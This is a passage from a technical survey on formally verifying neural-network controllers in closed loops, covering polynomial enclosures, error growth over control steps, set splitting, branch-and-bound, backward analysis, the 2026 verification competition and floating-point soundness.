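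A polynomial fitted to samples can have larger errors at the states between them, so the method bounds the error separately. Finding the largest difference between a polynomial and a network directly is too hard for existing solvers, even when the network is tiny. The method therefore replaces the polynomial with linear pieces that stay within a chosen tolerance of it. A mixed-integer solver can then find the largest difference between these pieces and the ReLU network, since both are piecewise linear. Adding the tolerance to this difference gives a sound remainder.

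They demonstrated the benefit on TORA, the cart with a rotating arm, using a network of 300 neurons. Each of the four state variables started in an interval only 0.01 wide. When they passed only the range of the network's output to Flow*, the enclosure became useless after two control steps. With the fitted polynomial, the enclosure stayed tight for all 20 steps.

Most of that benefit came from the linear terms. For a larger initial set, with intervals 0.1 wide, Dutta and colleagues print the polynomial they obtained:

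u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + quadratic terms.

No quadratic coefficient exceeds 0.00071. Together, the quadratic terms change the action by at most about 0.001 in this box, while the error interval is ±0.018. The method favors small quadratic terms because it fits a linear function first and penalizes large coefficients. Still, a linear function plus an error interval would have been nearly as good.

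*ReachNN* (2019) uses a Bernstein polynomial for the whole network instead of a regression. This works for any continuous activation, but the polynomial has as many variables as the network has inputs. With degree 3 in each variable, constructing it requires evaluating the network at 4ⁿ points for n inputs, which is 256 for TORA but almost 17 million for a quadrotor with 12 inputs. POLAR's Bernstein polynomials have one variable each, so a degree-3 polynomial requires four evaluations per neuron, or 768 for the quadrotor's 192 hidden neurons. The successor ReachNN*, which uses a graphics processor, ran out of memory on TORA when Huang and colleagues tested it, and they had to move it to a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory.

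### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA stores its polynomials in a different form, the polynomial zonotope. It extends the ordinary zonotope by allowing powers and products of the unknown factors:

c + Σ (α₁^e₁ · α₂^e₂ ⋯) g + Σ βⱼhⱼ, with all αᵢ and βⱼ between −1 and 1.

Each vector g has its own exponents e₁, e₂ and so on. The factors αᵢ can appear in several terms, so they can represent how the state variables depend on each other. Each factor βⱼ appears once and represents an independent error.

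A polynomial zonotope can be curved. With a single factor α, the points (α, α²) form part of a parabola. Any convex set that contains this curve also contains (0, 0.5), which is not on the curve. If that point were unsafe, no convex enclosure could prove the system safe, but the polynomial zonotope could. This motivates the method in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, which encloses each activation between two parallel curves instead of two straight lines.

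Wang and colleagues distinguish polynomial zonotopes from Taylor models. POLAR's polynomials are functions of the initial state, so the enclosure gives an approximate final state for each initial state. A polynomial zonotope's factors need not correspond to the initial state, so in general the zonotope describes only which states are reachable.

### Chebyshev polynomials

The choice of polynomial matters most when the interval is wide. The sigmoid is smooth for all real numbers, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±πi. Its Taylor series around zero therefore converges only within a distance of π, and beyond that distance, adding terms makes the approximation worse. Tanh has the same problem at π/2, which explains the limit of 1.57 on Verisig's expansions.

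Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace the Taylor polynomial with one that matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely toward its ends. They prove that this Chebyshev approximation, unlike the Taylor polynomial, can cover an interval of any width, with a degree that grows roughly in proportion to the width. The table gives the largest error of each approximation to the sigmoid between −4 and 4.

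| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.000000000058 |

Bernstein polynomials always converge, but slowly. Judged by convergence speed, they are a poor choice for smooth activations. Their main advantage is that their error for ReLU has a simple exact formula.

The gains shrink considerably in a closed loop. Xie and Alanwar changed only the polynomial and measured how large an initial set each method could handle. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed a set 1.05 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did for cruise control, and 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for TORA with sigmoid and tanh networks. The gains shrink because their method puts the remainders in a new box at every step, and the resulting growth limits both versions. On four published benchmarks with their original initial sets,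 including cruise control and TORA, the two enclosures agreed to eight digits. The choice of polynomial also made no difference with a ReLU controller. All of these proofs are for discrete-time models of the plants.

### When a polynomial is worth its cost

A linear function of 12 state variables has 13 coefficients, while a degree-4 polynomial in the same variables has 1,820. On a small enough set of states, the extra coefficients help little, because most controllers are almost linear there, as TORA's fitted polynomial shows. Preserving the action's dependence on the state matters more in that case, and linear bounds do this too.

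A tool can often make the sets small by splitting them. This favors linear bounds, which are quick to compute for many pieces. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), CORA's developers Koller, Ladner and Althoff entered it with ordinary zonotopes, splitting and a graphics processor to verify large networks without a plant. For the closed-loop competition in 2026, they used polynomial zonotopes, a more complex representation.

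When many state variables are uncertain, splitting the set takes a lot of computation, and a single curved enclosure of the whole set can take less despite its extra coefficients. The 2026 results are consistent with this: on the quadrotor, which starts with six uncertain variables, CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which uses linear bounds. But on the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CROWN-Reach produced a proof and CORA did not. The two tools also enclose the plant differently, so the network bounds alone may not explain either result.

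## Carrying the enclosure through many control steps

Proving a property over five seconds of cruise control takes fifty successive enclosures. Each starts from the set the previous one produced, including any excess, and a wider input set loosens the bounds on the network. This accumulated excess is the main practical limit on the horizon. Tools can slow its growth by passing more information from one step to the next or by splitting the set of states. The growth also depends on how the controller was trained.

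### How the error grows

In the small loop, every step halves the state, so ten steps shrink [−1, 1] to about [−0.001, 0.001]. Interval propagation multiplies the width of the enclosure by 1.5 at each step, which gives about [−58, 58] after ten steps. Linear bounds with a slope of 0.5 multiply the width by 0.75 at each step, so the enclosure shrinks to about [−0.056, 0.056], which is still about 58 times as wide as the true set.

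The excess in this example is always the same fraction of the width. With curved functions the fraction itself rises, because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the width. A simplified model of such a loop is

w⁺ = 0.8w + 0.5w²,

where w is half the enclosure's width. The first term represents the controller's stabilizing effect and the second the approximation error. The enclosure shrinks if w starts below 0.4 and grows if it starts above. From 0.3, it falls to 0.12 in ten steps. From 0.5, it rises slowly at first, to 0.53 and then 0.56, but it reaches 4.4 after ten steps and 94 after twelve.

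A threshold of this kind would explain why a tool can fail completely on one initial set and succeed on a smaller one. In the competition results of Sasaki and colleagues, CORA verifies the cart-pole problem, which has 500 control steps, only after cutting the range of each variable to 40 percent of the original.

Shen and Chou measured how DiffReach's enclosure grows for a quadrotor flown by a neural controller. At the original horizon, the enclosure's median volume was 1.9 times that of the region reached by sampled trajectories. At five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6. This ratio understates the growth because it excludes the 42 percent of runs in which the enclosure became infinitely large.

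### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Many tools use one kind of set for the plant and another for the network. JuliaReach, for instance, uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. In general, neither converts exactly into the other. The easy solution is to put a box around the set at every conversion, but this discards the relations between variables at each control step.

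Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, describe how JuliaReach avoids most of this loss. They use a structured zonotope, which is the sum of a zonotope with one generator per variable and an upright box. To convert a Taylor model, the tool keeps the linear terms as generators and encloses everything else in the box. In their example, a and b vary between −1 and 1, and the state is

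x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b².

Each squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 ± 0.3. The structured zonotope is therefore

x₁ = 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b ± 0.3.

This set has an area of 4.84, whereas plain interval arithmetic on the original formulas gives a box with an area of 6.72. The conversion back to a Taylor model is exact, because the last two lines already consist of a linear polynomial plus a remainder.

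JuliaReach also limits what it converts. It passes the zonotope through the network to find the possible actions, turns only these actions back into a Taylor model, and attaches them to the Taylor model it already had for the state. The published algorithm, however, gives the actions their own variables. It keeps the relations among the states and those among the actions, but loses the link from each state to its action. DiffReach keeps this link by writing both in terms of the same z.

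Schilling and colleagues tested the method on the unicycle benchmark, a simple car model with four state variables. The state must be inside a small goal region after 50 control steps. NNV, which converts sets without preserving these relations, lost precision quickly and ran out of memory. JuliaReach could not prove the property for the whole initial set because its bound on one coordinate extended slightly outside the goal region. After splitting the set into 24 parts, it completed the proof in 93 seconds.

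Sherlock, which implements the polynomial fitting of Dutta and colleagues, didn't need to split the initial set for the unicycle, though it took 526 seconds. It doesn't need to convert between kinds of set, but it analyzes each of the network's outputs separately. On a double pendulum with two motors, its enclosure diverged after seven control steps, even with each dimension of the initial set split into 30,000 pieces. JuliaReach handled the same pendulum without splitting.

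### One step at a time or several at once

Concrete analysis puts a box around the states after every step and starts the next step from that box. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one long formula and bounds the final state directly in terms of the first. In the small loop both give the same result, because a single state variable has no other variable to be related to. The difference appears with two. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v:

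p⁺ = p + v,  v⁺ = v + u,  u = −0.5p − v.

The new velocity is −0.5p. Substituting these formulas into themselves shows that four steps multiply both p and v by exactly −0.25. If p and v both start in [−1, 1], symbolic analysis gives a position in [−0.25, 0.25] after four steps.

Concrete analysis, even with exact arithmetic at each step, gives these bounds:

| Step | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
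| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±2 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.5 | ±1 |
| 3 | ±3.5 | ±1.25 |
| 4 | ±4.75 | ±1.75 |

The final range of positions is 19 times too wide and would keep growing, although the cart is coming to rest. As with the rotating square, each box adds corners that the system never reaches. Here they are mostly states in which the cart has a large position and is moving further away.

Symbolic analysis takes more computation because the formula contains a copy of the plant and network for every step. The cruise control network has 100 neurons, so fifty steps amount to a network with 5,000 neurons plus fifty copies of the plant. An exact mixed-integer encoding adds a binary variable for every unstable ReLU in every copy. Linear bounds scale better, but a backward pass from step k goes through all k steps, so the work of bounding every step grows with the square of the horizon. Akinwande and colleagues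 cite an emergency braking system with an image-based controller, for which earlier researchers could unroll at most three steps. That left 39 percent of the state space undecided.

Bounding all steps jointly sometimes adds little precision. Shen and Chou compared it with DiffReach, which works step by step, over ten steps of a randomly initialized neural model. Joint bounding gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. One likely reason for the small difference is that DiffReach passes a linear Taylor model from step to step instead of a box. POLAR's enclosures are also partly symbolic, because their polynomials are written in terms of the initial state.

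Hybrid schemes restart from a new box only occasionally. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) cover the first 47 steps of the unicycle problem with four symbolic runs of ten steps and one of seven, so the tool restarts from a new box five times instead of 47. Within each run, a quick concrete pass first finds a box for every intermediate state, because the symbolic problem uses bounds on the plant's nonlinear terms that hold only over a stated range.

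### Splitting the initial set

Splitting works because the error shrinks faster than the set. In the simplified model above, a set with w = 0.5 leads to a useless enclosure, but each of its halves has w = 0.25 and shrinks toward zero. When Shen and Chou split a set into eight parts and analyzed them in parallel on a graphics processor, the volume of the enclosure fell by 70 percent, while the running time only about doubled. In their long quadrotor runs, using eight parts also reduced the excess from 18.6-fold to 6.2-fold and the share of infinite enclosures from 42 to 24 percent.

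The number of parts grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. Cutting each of n variables into k pieces produces kⁿ boxes. Halving every variable gives 16 boxes for a plant with four uncertain variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. Tools therefore cut some variables more finely than others, as these examples from the 2026 competition show:

| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces per variable | Parts |
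|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |

CROWN-Reach left two of the quadrotor's six uncertain variables unsplit. Splitting each of the six into eight intervals would have produced 262,144 parts. The number of parts also depends on the tool. On TORA, CROWN-Reach needed one-twentieth as many as JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's high count to approximation error that is hard to control with this ReLU network.

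Splitting the initial set can also waste computation later. In JuliaReach's 2021 analysis of the unicycle, the enclosures from the 24 parts soon overlapped almost completely, because the controller steers different starting states onto nearly the same path. The tool then computed almost the same sets 24 times for most of the 50 steps.

### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

An alternative is to split only where the bounds are too loose, whether at the first step or a later one. Branch-and-bound does this systematically. It computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and repeats this on each half. Open-loop verifiers already use it to split either the input region or the range of a single neuron.

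In *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), Akinwande and colleagues apply branch-and-bound to the closed loop with a tool called CLIPPER. They unroll the plant and network over the full horizon into one graph, and CLIPPER can split any state variable at any step or any neuron in any copy of the network. To choose a split, it runs a backward pass and estimates how strongly each candidate affects the bound to be improved.

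If CLIPPER divides the possible states at an intermediate step, such as step 15, into two cells, the tighter bounds for one cell hold only for trajectories that go through that cell. CLIPPER therefore recomputes the later sets separately for each cell, and the proof succeeds only if every cell passes.

CLIPPER uses linear bounds throughout, so it also has to enclose the plant with them. It bounds each nonlinear function on a grid of points, then places one linear function below all the lower bounds and another above all the upper bounds, optimizing the slopes as α-CROWN does. Breaking the function into elementary operations, as auto_LiRPA does, gave an enclosure with less than a third of the volume at step 15 of the unicycle problem, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. The time CLIPPER's method saves can be used for more splitting.

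Akinwande and colleagues tested whether intermediate splits help, allowing CLIPPER 96 parts in total. When it could split at any step, the final enclosure was 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for the attitude control of a rigid body than when it could split only the initial set. Running times rose by 25 and 15 percent, respectively.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of the competition benchmarks. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error in these problems comes from the plant, so better bounds on the network alone would not help much.

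The table compares running times in seconds on discrete-time versions of the benchmarks. OvertPoly, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, uses a mixed-integer encoding and accepts only ReLU controllers.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60 | 12 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | unknown | not supported |
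| Navigation, standard controller | 865 | 265 | not supported |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 106 | 7.4 | not supported |

CLIPPER verified six of the eight problems whose properties hold. No tool in the comparison solved the other two, the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because these vehicles turn, which rotates the set of states, while CLIPPER still reports each set as an axis-aligned box.

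We can infer little from these results about continuous time, where CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the quadrotor. The researchers ran all the tools on Euler models and had to modify CROWN-Reach's code to do so. They also ran CORA on cruise control with a less precise setting than in the competition, because the usual one crashed. Four further properties turned out to be false in these tests, although continuous-time tools had verified three of them in the competition. The Euler steps, or some other difference in the set-up, must have changed the results for those three.

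### Working backward from the unsafe set or the goal

Forward enclosures are usually loosest at the end of the horizon. One way to avoid the last few forward steps is to compute backward from the unsafe set and check whether the resulting set intersects the forward enclosure. In the small loop, suppose states with x ≥ 2 are unsafe. Interval propagation gives [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and [−2.25, 2.25] after two, so it cannot prove the second step safe. But only states with x ≥ 4 can enter the unsafe set in one step. The forward enclosure after one step contains none of these states and no unsafe states, so both steps are safe.

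An avoid property requires an over-approximation of the backward set, containing every state that might lead to an unsafe state. A reach property requires an under-approximation, containing only states certain to reach the goal. If the forward enclosure fits inside this under-approximation, every trajectory reaches the goal.

Backward analysis is difficult because a network has no simple inverse. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among states whose successor could lie in the target. The solver first searches the whole operating range, over which the bounds on the plant are loose. The resulting box becomes the next search range, and the process repeats until the box stops shrinking noticeably. For the unicycle, the final box had less than one-fortieth of the volume that an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, obtained.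 For attitude control, it was almost 3,000 times smaller.

For the under-approximation, their most successful method samples points from this outer box and keeps those that land in the target. It fits a large box among these points, then runs a forward analysis to prove that every state in the box reaches the target. The proof does not depend on the sampling, which is used only to choose the box.

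FABRIC, the combined strategy, uses forward analysis for at least three-quarters of the horizon. The table shows running times in seconds with the largest controller for each plant.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC was about seven times faster for each property, even though it replaced only the last three of 50 steps. But a single forward run can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate backward computation for each. Its two runs took 793 seconds in total, which makes it closer to four times faster overall. For attitude control, the combined time was twice that of forward analysis, and TORA was too easy to justify the extra work. The researchers chose by hand how to divide the steps between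 forward and backward analysis, and they leave automating that choice to future work.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Two controllers can perform the same task safely and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The navigation benchmark tests this. A robot starts at rest with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. It must avoid a square obstacle spanning 1 to 2 in each coordinate and be within 0.5 of the origin in each coordinate after six seconds (30 control steps).

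The benchmark includes two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The first was trained with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. For the second, the developers represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights using the network's response to the whole set. A network that reacts very differently to neighbouring states does badly under this training and is also hard to enclose.

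CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds, but took 412 seconds for the standard one and had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach split the set into 640 parts and took 135 seconds for the standard controller, compared with 25 parts and 22 seconds for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the set-trained controller. The standard controller is also safe, so training on sets made safety easier to prove but was not necessary to achieve it.

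Training can also target the size of the reachable set itself. This requires a reachability tool that is differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the enclosure. Shen and Chou built DiffReach for this purpose and published it in May 2026. They train a network to minimize

prediction or tracking error + λ·log(1 + V),

where V adds up the widths of the enclosure over all state variables and steps, and λ sets how much this matters. The logarithm keeps a few huge enclosures from dominating the training. Early in training most enclosures are huge, so the procedure begins with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it.

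They tested this on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random initial sets. Networks trained this way had much tighter enclosures than ordinary ones and were only slightly less accurate. The method applies to both controllers and neural networks that model the plant.

DiffReach is also fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Shen and Chou's planner generates many possible action sequences, computes a reachable set for each, and penalizes those that are unsafe or very uncertain. The planner ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm. In simulations with large disturbances, the planner, using specially trained models, succeeded more often than an ordinary planner using ordinary models. The guarantees apply only to the learned model of the plant. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error to the reachable sets, but their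 experiments do not include one.

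## Reading a verdict and checking that it can be trusted

A few standard steps can often resolve an "unknown" verdict. A "verified" verdict also needs checking, because the proof applies only to a mathematical model. The real machine rounds numbers, moves slightly differently from the model and has sensors that sometimes fail.

### What to do after "unknown"

Looking for a violation takes the least computation, and it is worth doing first because no amount of extra precision can verify an unsafe system. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. It also helps to check the corners of the initial set. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach found violations in the airplane and double pendulum benchmarks by starting every uncertain variable at its largest permitted value. Random sampling rarely gets close to such a point. The airplane has six uncertain variables, and only one random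 sample in a million has all six in the top tenth of their ranges.

A reachability run from the same starting state then confirms the violation if a whole enclosure lies in the unsafe set. Suppose numerical error in the small loop widens the successor of x = 1 to [0.4999, 0.5001]. This interval proves a violation if states with x ≥ 0.45 are unsafe, but not if the threshold is 0.5. JuliaReach confirmed the airplane violation within seven control steps and the double pendulum violation within eighteen, each in about two seconds or less.

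If the search finds nothing, the user can split the initial set or tighten the enclosure. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of undecided piece. A mixed piece contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no method can give it a single verdict. A loose piece contains only safe or only unsafe starting states, but its enclosure is too wide to show this.

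In the small loop, suppose again that the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 0.45. The starting interval [0, 1] is mixed, because only states from 0.9 upward violate the requirement after one step. Splitting at 0.9 separates these states from the safe ones, but splitting at 0.5 leaves the upper half mixed. If the unsafe states are instead those with x ≥ 1.2, the problem with the starting interval [−1, 1] is only that its computed bound is too loose, and a tighter method such as linear bounds settles the verdict without splitting.

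A tool cannot directly determine which kind of piece it has. Geng and colleagues simulate 1,000 trajectories and fit a statistical model that predicts how close each starting state comes to a violation. If the prediction changes sign within a piece, they cut across the predicted boundary. Otherwise, they cut along the variable that most affects the controller's actions. The statistical model only guides the search, so a bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. After 800 seconds on a cart-pole problem with four uncertain variables, this method left 8.2 percent of the initial set undecided, while halving every variable's range left 21.9 percent.

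Tighter bounds take longer to compute, which leaves less time for splitting. For a braking car with a camera, Geng and colleagues compared several ways to bound the network over 20 control steps:

| Method | Average width of the computed safety margin | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1.96 | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, mixed forward and backward pass | 0.62 | 1.9 s |
| Linear bounds, full backward pass (CROWN) | 0.23 | 98 s |

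They chose the middle method because it can analyze about 50 pieces in the time that CROWN takes for one.

Sometimes only the final check is too loose. In the unicycle benchmark, the car enters its goal region at the last moment, so the enclosure for the whole last time interval also contains states from just before it arrives. JuliaReach therefore evaluates its enclosure at exactly ten seconds.

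When none of this works, the user can still prove the property for a smaller initial set. When several variables are uncertain, the loss of volume is easy to underestimate because the reductions multiply. In the CartPole benchmark, CORA cut the range of each of the four variables to 40 percent, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume. JuliaReach's smaller set for the quadrotor has a trillionth of the original volume.

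The original set could be covered with many small boxes, each verified separately. Dividing each CartPole variable's range into three would give 81 boxes, each smaller than the one CORA verified. At the same speed, verifying them all would take about five hours, though boxes away from the center may be harder. The same approach would require a trillion boxes for the quadrotor.

A proof that covers a smaller initial set can still be useful if an operator can ensure that the system starts inside that set. JuliaReach proves the spacecraft docking property for starting velocities up to 0.14 in each direction, half the intended limit. A mission could adopt this lower limit. Reports of such proofs should state both the initial set covered and the one originally intended.

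### The 2026 competition

The best recent evidence on what closed-loop tools can decide comes from a competition whose results were published in July 2026. Sasaki and colleagues describe it as a friendly competition that does not rank its entrants. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The organizers ran them all on the same 64-core server and published the code, so anyone can repeat the runs.

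The times are not fully comparable even on equal hardware, because the tools use different programming languages and their developers choose the settings for each benchmark. The CORA team, for instance, tuned its settings for every problem. A new user with a new system would have to do this tuning first.

The table gives selected 2026 verdicts with times in seconds, and the 2025 times in parentheses. The verdicts were the same in both years.

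| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 (30) | verified, 3,466 (3,485) | unknown, 9.5 (11) |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 (100) | no result listed | unknown, 7.5 (4.5) |
| CartPole | verified on a smaller set, 227 (241) | unknown, 6.5 (6.4) | no result listed |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 (4.2) | verified, 67 (67) | verified, 825 (2,399) |
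| TORA, ReLU controller | verified, 9.0 (9.7) | verified, 2.9 (2.8) | verified, 66 (232) |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 (8.1) | verified, 10.5 (10.1) | verified, 7.1 (16) |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 (3.4) | verified, 3.2 (3.5) | verified, 7.2 (5.7) |

CROWN-Reach's CartPole result appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which is presumably the same problem.

CartPole has a long horizon of 500 control steps over ten seconds, and its requirement is very strict. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. An enclosure slightly too wide therefore fails, even if the pole is clearly balanced.

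The initial set in spacecraft docking also leaves little room for error, which probably adds to the difficulty caused by the nonlinear speed limit. At its closest starting point, the spacecraft is about 99 metres from the target, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. It may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, less than 2 percent below the limit, before the first control step. Halving the permitted starting velocities reduces the highest starting speed to 0.198 metres per second, about half the limit, and JuliaReach then finds a proof.

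Most of the progress since 2025 is in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries, which made it two to four times faster on several problems, but it became slower on a few others, including attitude control and docking. The other three tools took about as long as before. NNV took part in 2025 but is missing from the 2026 results. It had verified the single pendulum only after splitting the initial set into 1,400 pieces, whereas JuliaReach needed 12.

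Little had changed the previous year either. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that CORA was the only returning tool to improve on its 2024 result, verifying one more problem. The benchmarks stayed the same throughout, so this suggests that the hard problems remain difficult for current methods.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what makes modern networks difficult to verify. Their networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and none of them processes images or raw laser scans. Success on the whole set would therefore be little evidence that a tool can verify a controller that drives by camera.

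### Results that need a second look

The symbols in the competition's tables do not always mean what they seem to. For attitude control, immrax's table shows a time of 0.9 seconds and a cross, which stands for "falsified". But according to the text on the same result, the developers "were able to verify the benchmark". The 2025 report contains the same contradiction.

Other parts of the two reports support the table. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that immrax found counterexamples for both the single pendulum and attitude control, which they attribute to its continuous feedback. The text supports the single pendulum verdict with a simulated run, but for attitude control it shows only a reachable set. The benchmark's description may have added to the confusion. It requires the system to avoid an unsafe set, but then states that the aim is to show that this specification does not hold.

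The reports alone do not show which verdict is right. The other three tools' proofs do not help, because they concern a controller that holds each action for a tenth of a second. To find out, a reader would have to run the published code and look for a trajectory that enters the unsafe set.

A proof that covers only a smaller initial set can also be marked as either verified or unknown. CORA's table marks CartPole as verified, with an asterisk for the smaller set. JuliaReach's results for the quadrotor and docking are marked as unknown, although it too has proofs for smaller sets. The times beside these two entries, 9.5 and 7.5 seconds, match those the text gives for the proofs on the smaller sets, so they are probably not the times of failed attempts on the full problems.

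The names of the double pendulum's two controllers can mislead. The "more robust" controller fails a test that requires all four variables to stay between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" one passes a looser test that lets them range from −1.7 to 2. Because the tests differ, the results do not show which controller is safer.

Two tools can return the same verdict under different assumptions. The unicycle's equations include a small bounded error in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

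### Rounding errors in the tool and in the controller

Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a tool that computes an upper bound of 0.49999999 might have rounded it down from a value above 0.5. Sound tools prevent this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Bugs can cause larger errors than rounding, as with the CORA results from 2023 that failed to contain simulated trajectories. A quick check is to simulate many runs and confirm that every one stays inside the enclosure.

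Careful rounding in the tool does not account for rounding in the controller. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. The bounds of a practically sound verifier would also contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The two networks' outputs differ partly because the order of additions matters on a computer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1.

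The order of additions can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depended on such details and tested several leading verifiers on them, including β-CROWN, which is related to the verifier used in CROWN-Reach. None of the verifiers' guarantees covered every possible deployment. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks go wrong.

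Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the effect on ordinary image classifiers. The certifier he tested proves that small changes to an image cannot alter the network's answer. It uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. He still found certificates that were false for the deployed network, but only for extremely small changes:

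| Number format of the network | Size of the changes that refuted a certificate |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The usual tests for these classifiers allow changes between 0.14 and 0.3. Murray's search found no false certificates at these sizes for normally trained 32-bit networks. However, someone who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. One network modified this way lost almost no accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false.

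Murray bounds the rounding error separately. The original check requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than Lε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the input and L limits how fast the lead can shrink. The new check raises this threshold to Lε + D, where D bounds the effect of rounding. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates on most networks. The theory covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh, whose computer implementations introduce rounding of their own. Verisig accepts only sigmoid and tanh networks, so it could not use this method as it stands.

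A closed loop can shrink rounding errors or accumulate them. If rounding changes each action in the small loop by at most δ, the total error e in the state follows e⁺ = 0.5e + δ and never exceeds 2δ. In a loop that did not shrink old errors, the total could reach 500δ after 500 steps. With 32-bit numbers near 1, δ is about 10⁻⁷, so the total could reach about 0.00005. With 16-bit numbers, δ is about 0.0005 and the total could reach 0.25, far more than the CartPole tolerance of 0.001.

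Small embedded processors often use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. According to *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems*, current reachability analysis assumes real-valued arithmetic instead. Fixed-point arithmetic may be easier to handle than floating point, because its rounding error has a known limit. A tool can add that limit to the controller's output and repeat the proof.

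In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) also account for small errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They describe the loop as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other disturbs them, and a proof must hold whatever the second player does.

### A verified racing car that crashed

For a physical machine, an inaccurate model is usually a bigger danger than rounding error. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested this on a small autonomous racing car. They verified its controllers with Verisig, then drove it in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one.

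The car steers by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. The model's four state variables are the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading. The throttle is constant, so the network controls only the steering. Hybrid-system tools rarely support the arctangent in the full equations, so Ivanov and colleagues set the car's sideways slip to zero. They report no significant loss of accuracy at low speed.

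The model calculates the length of each laser ray by dividing the distance to the wall by the cosine of the ray's angle. If a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the heading becomes a large uncertainty in the ray's length.

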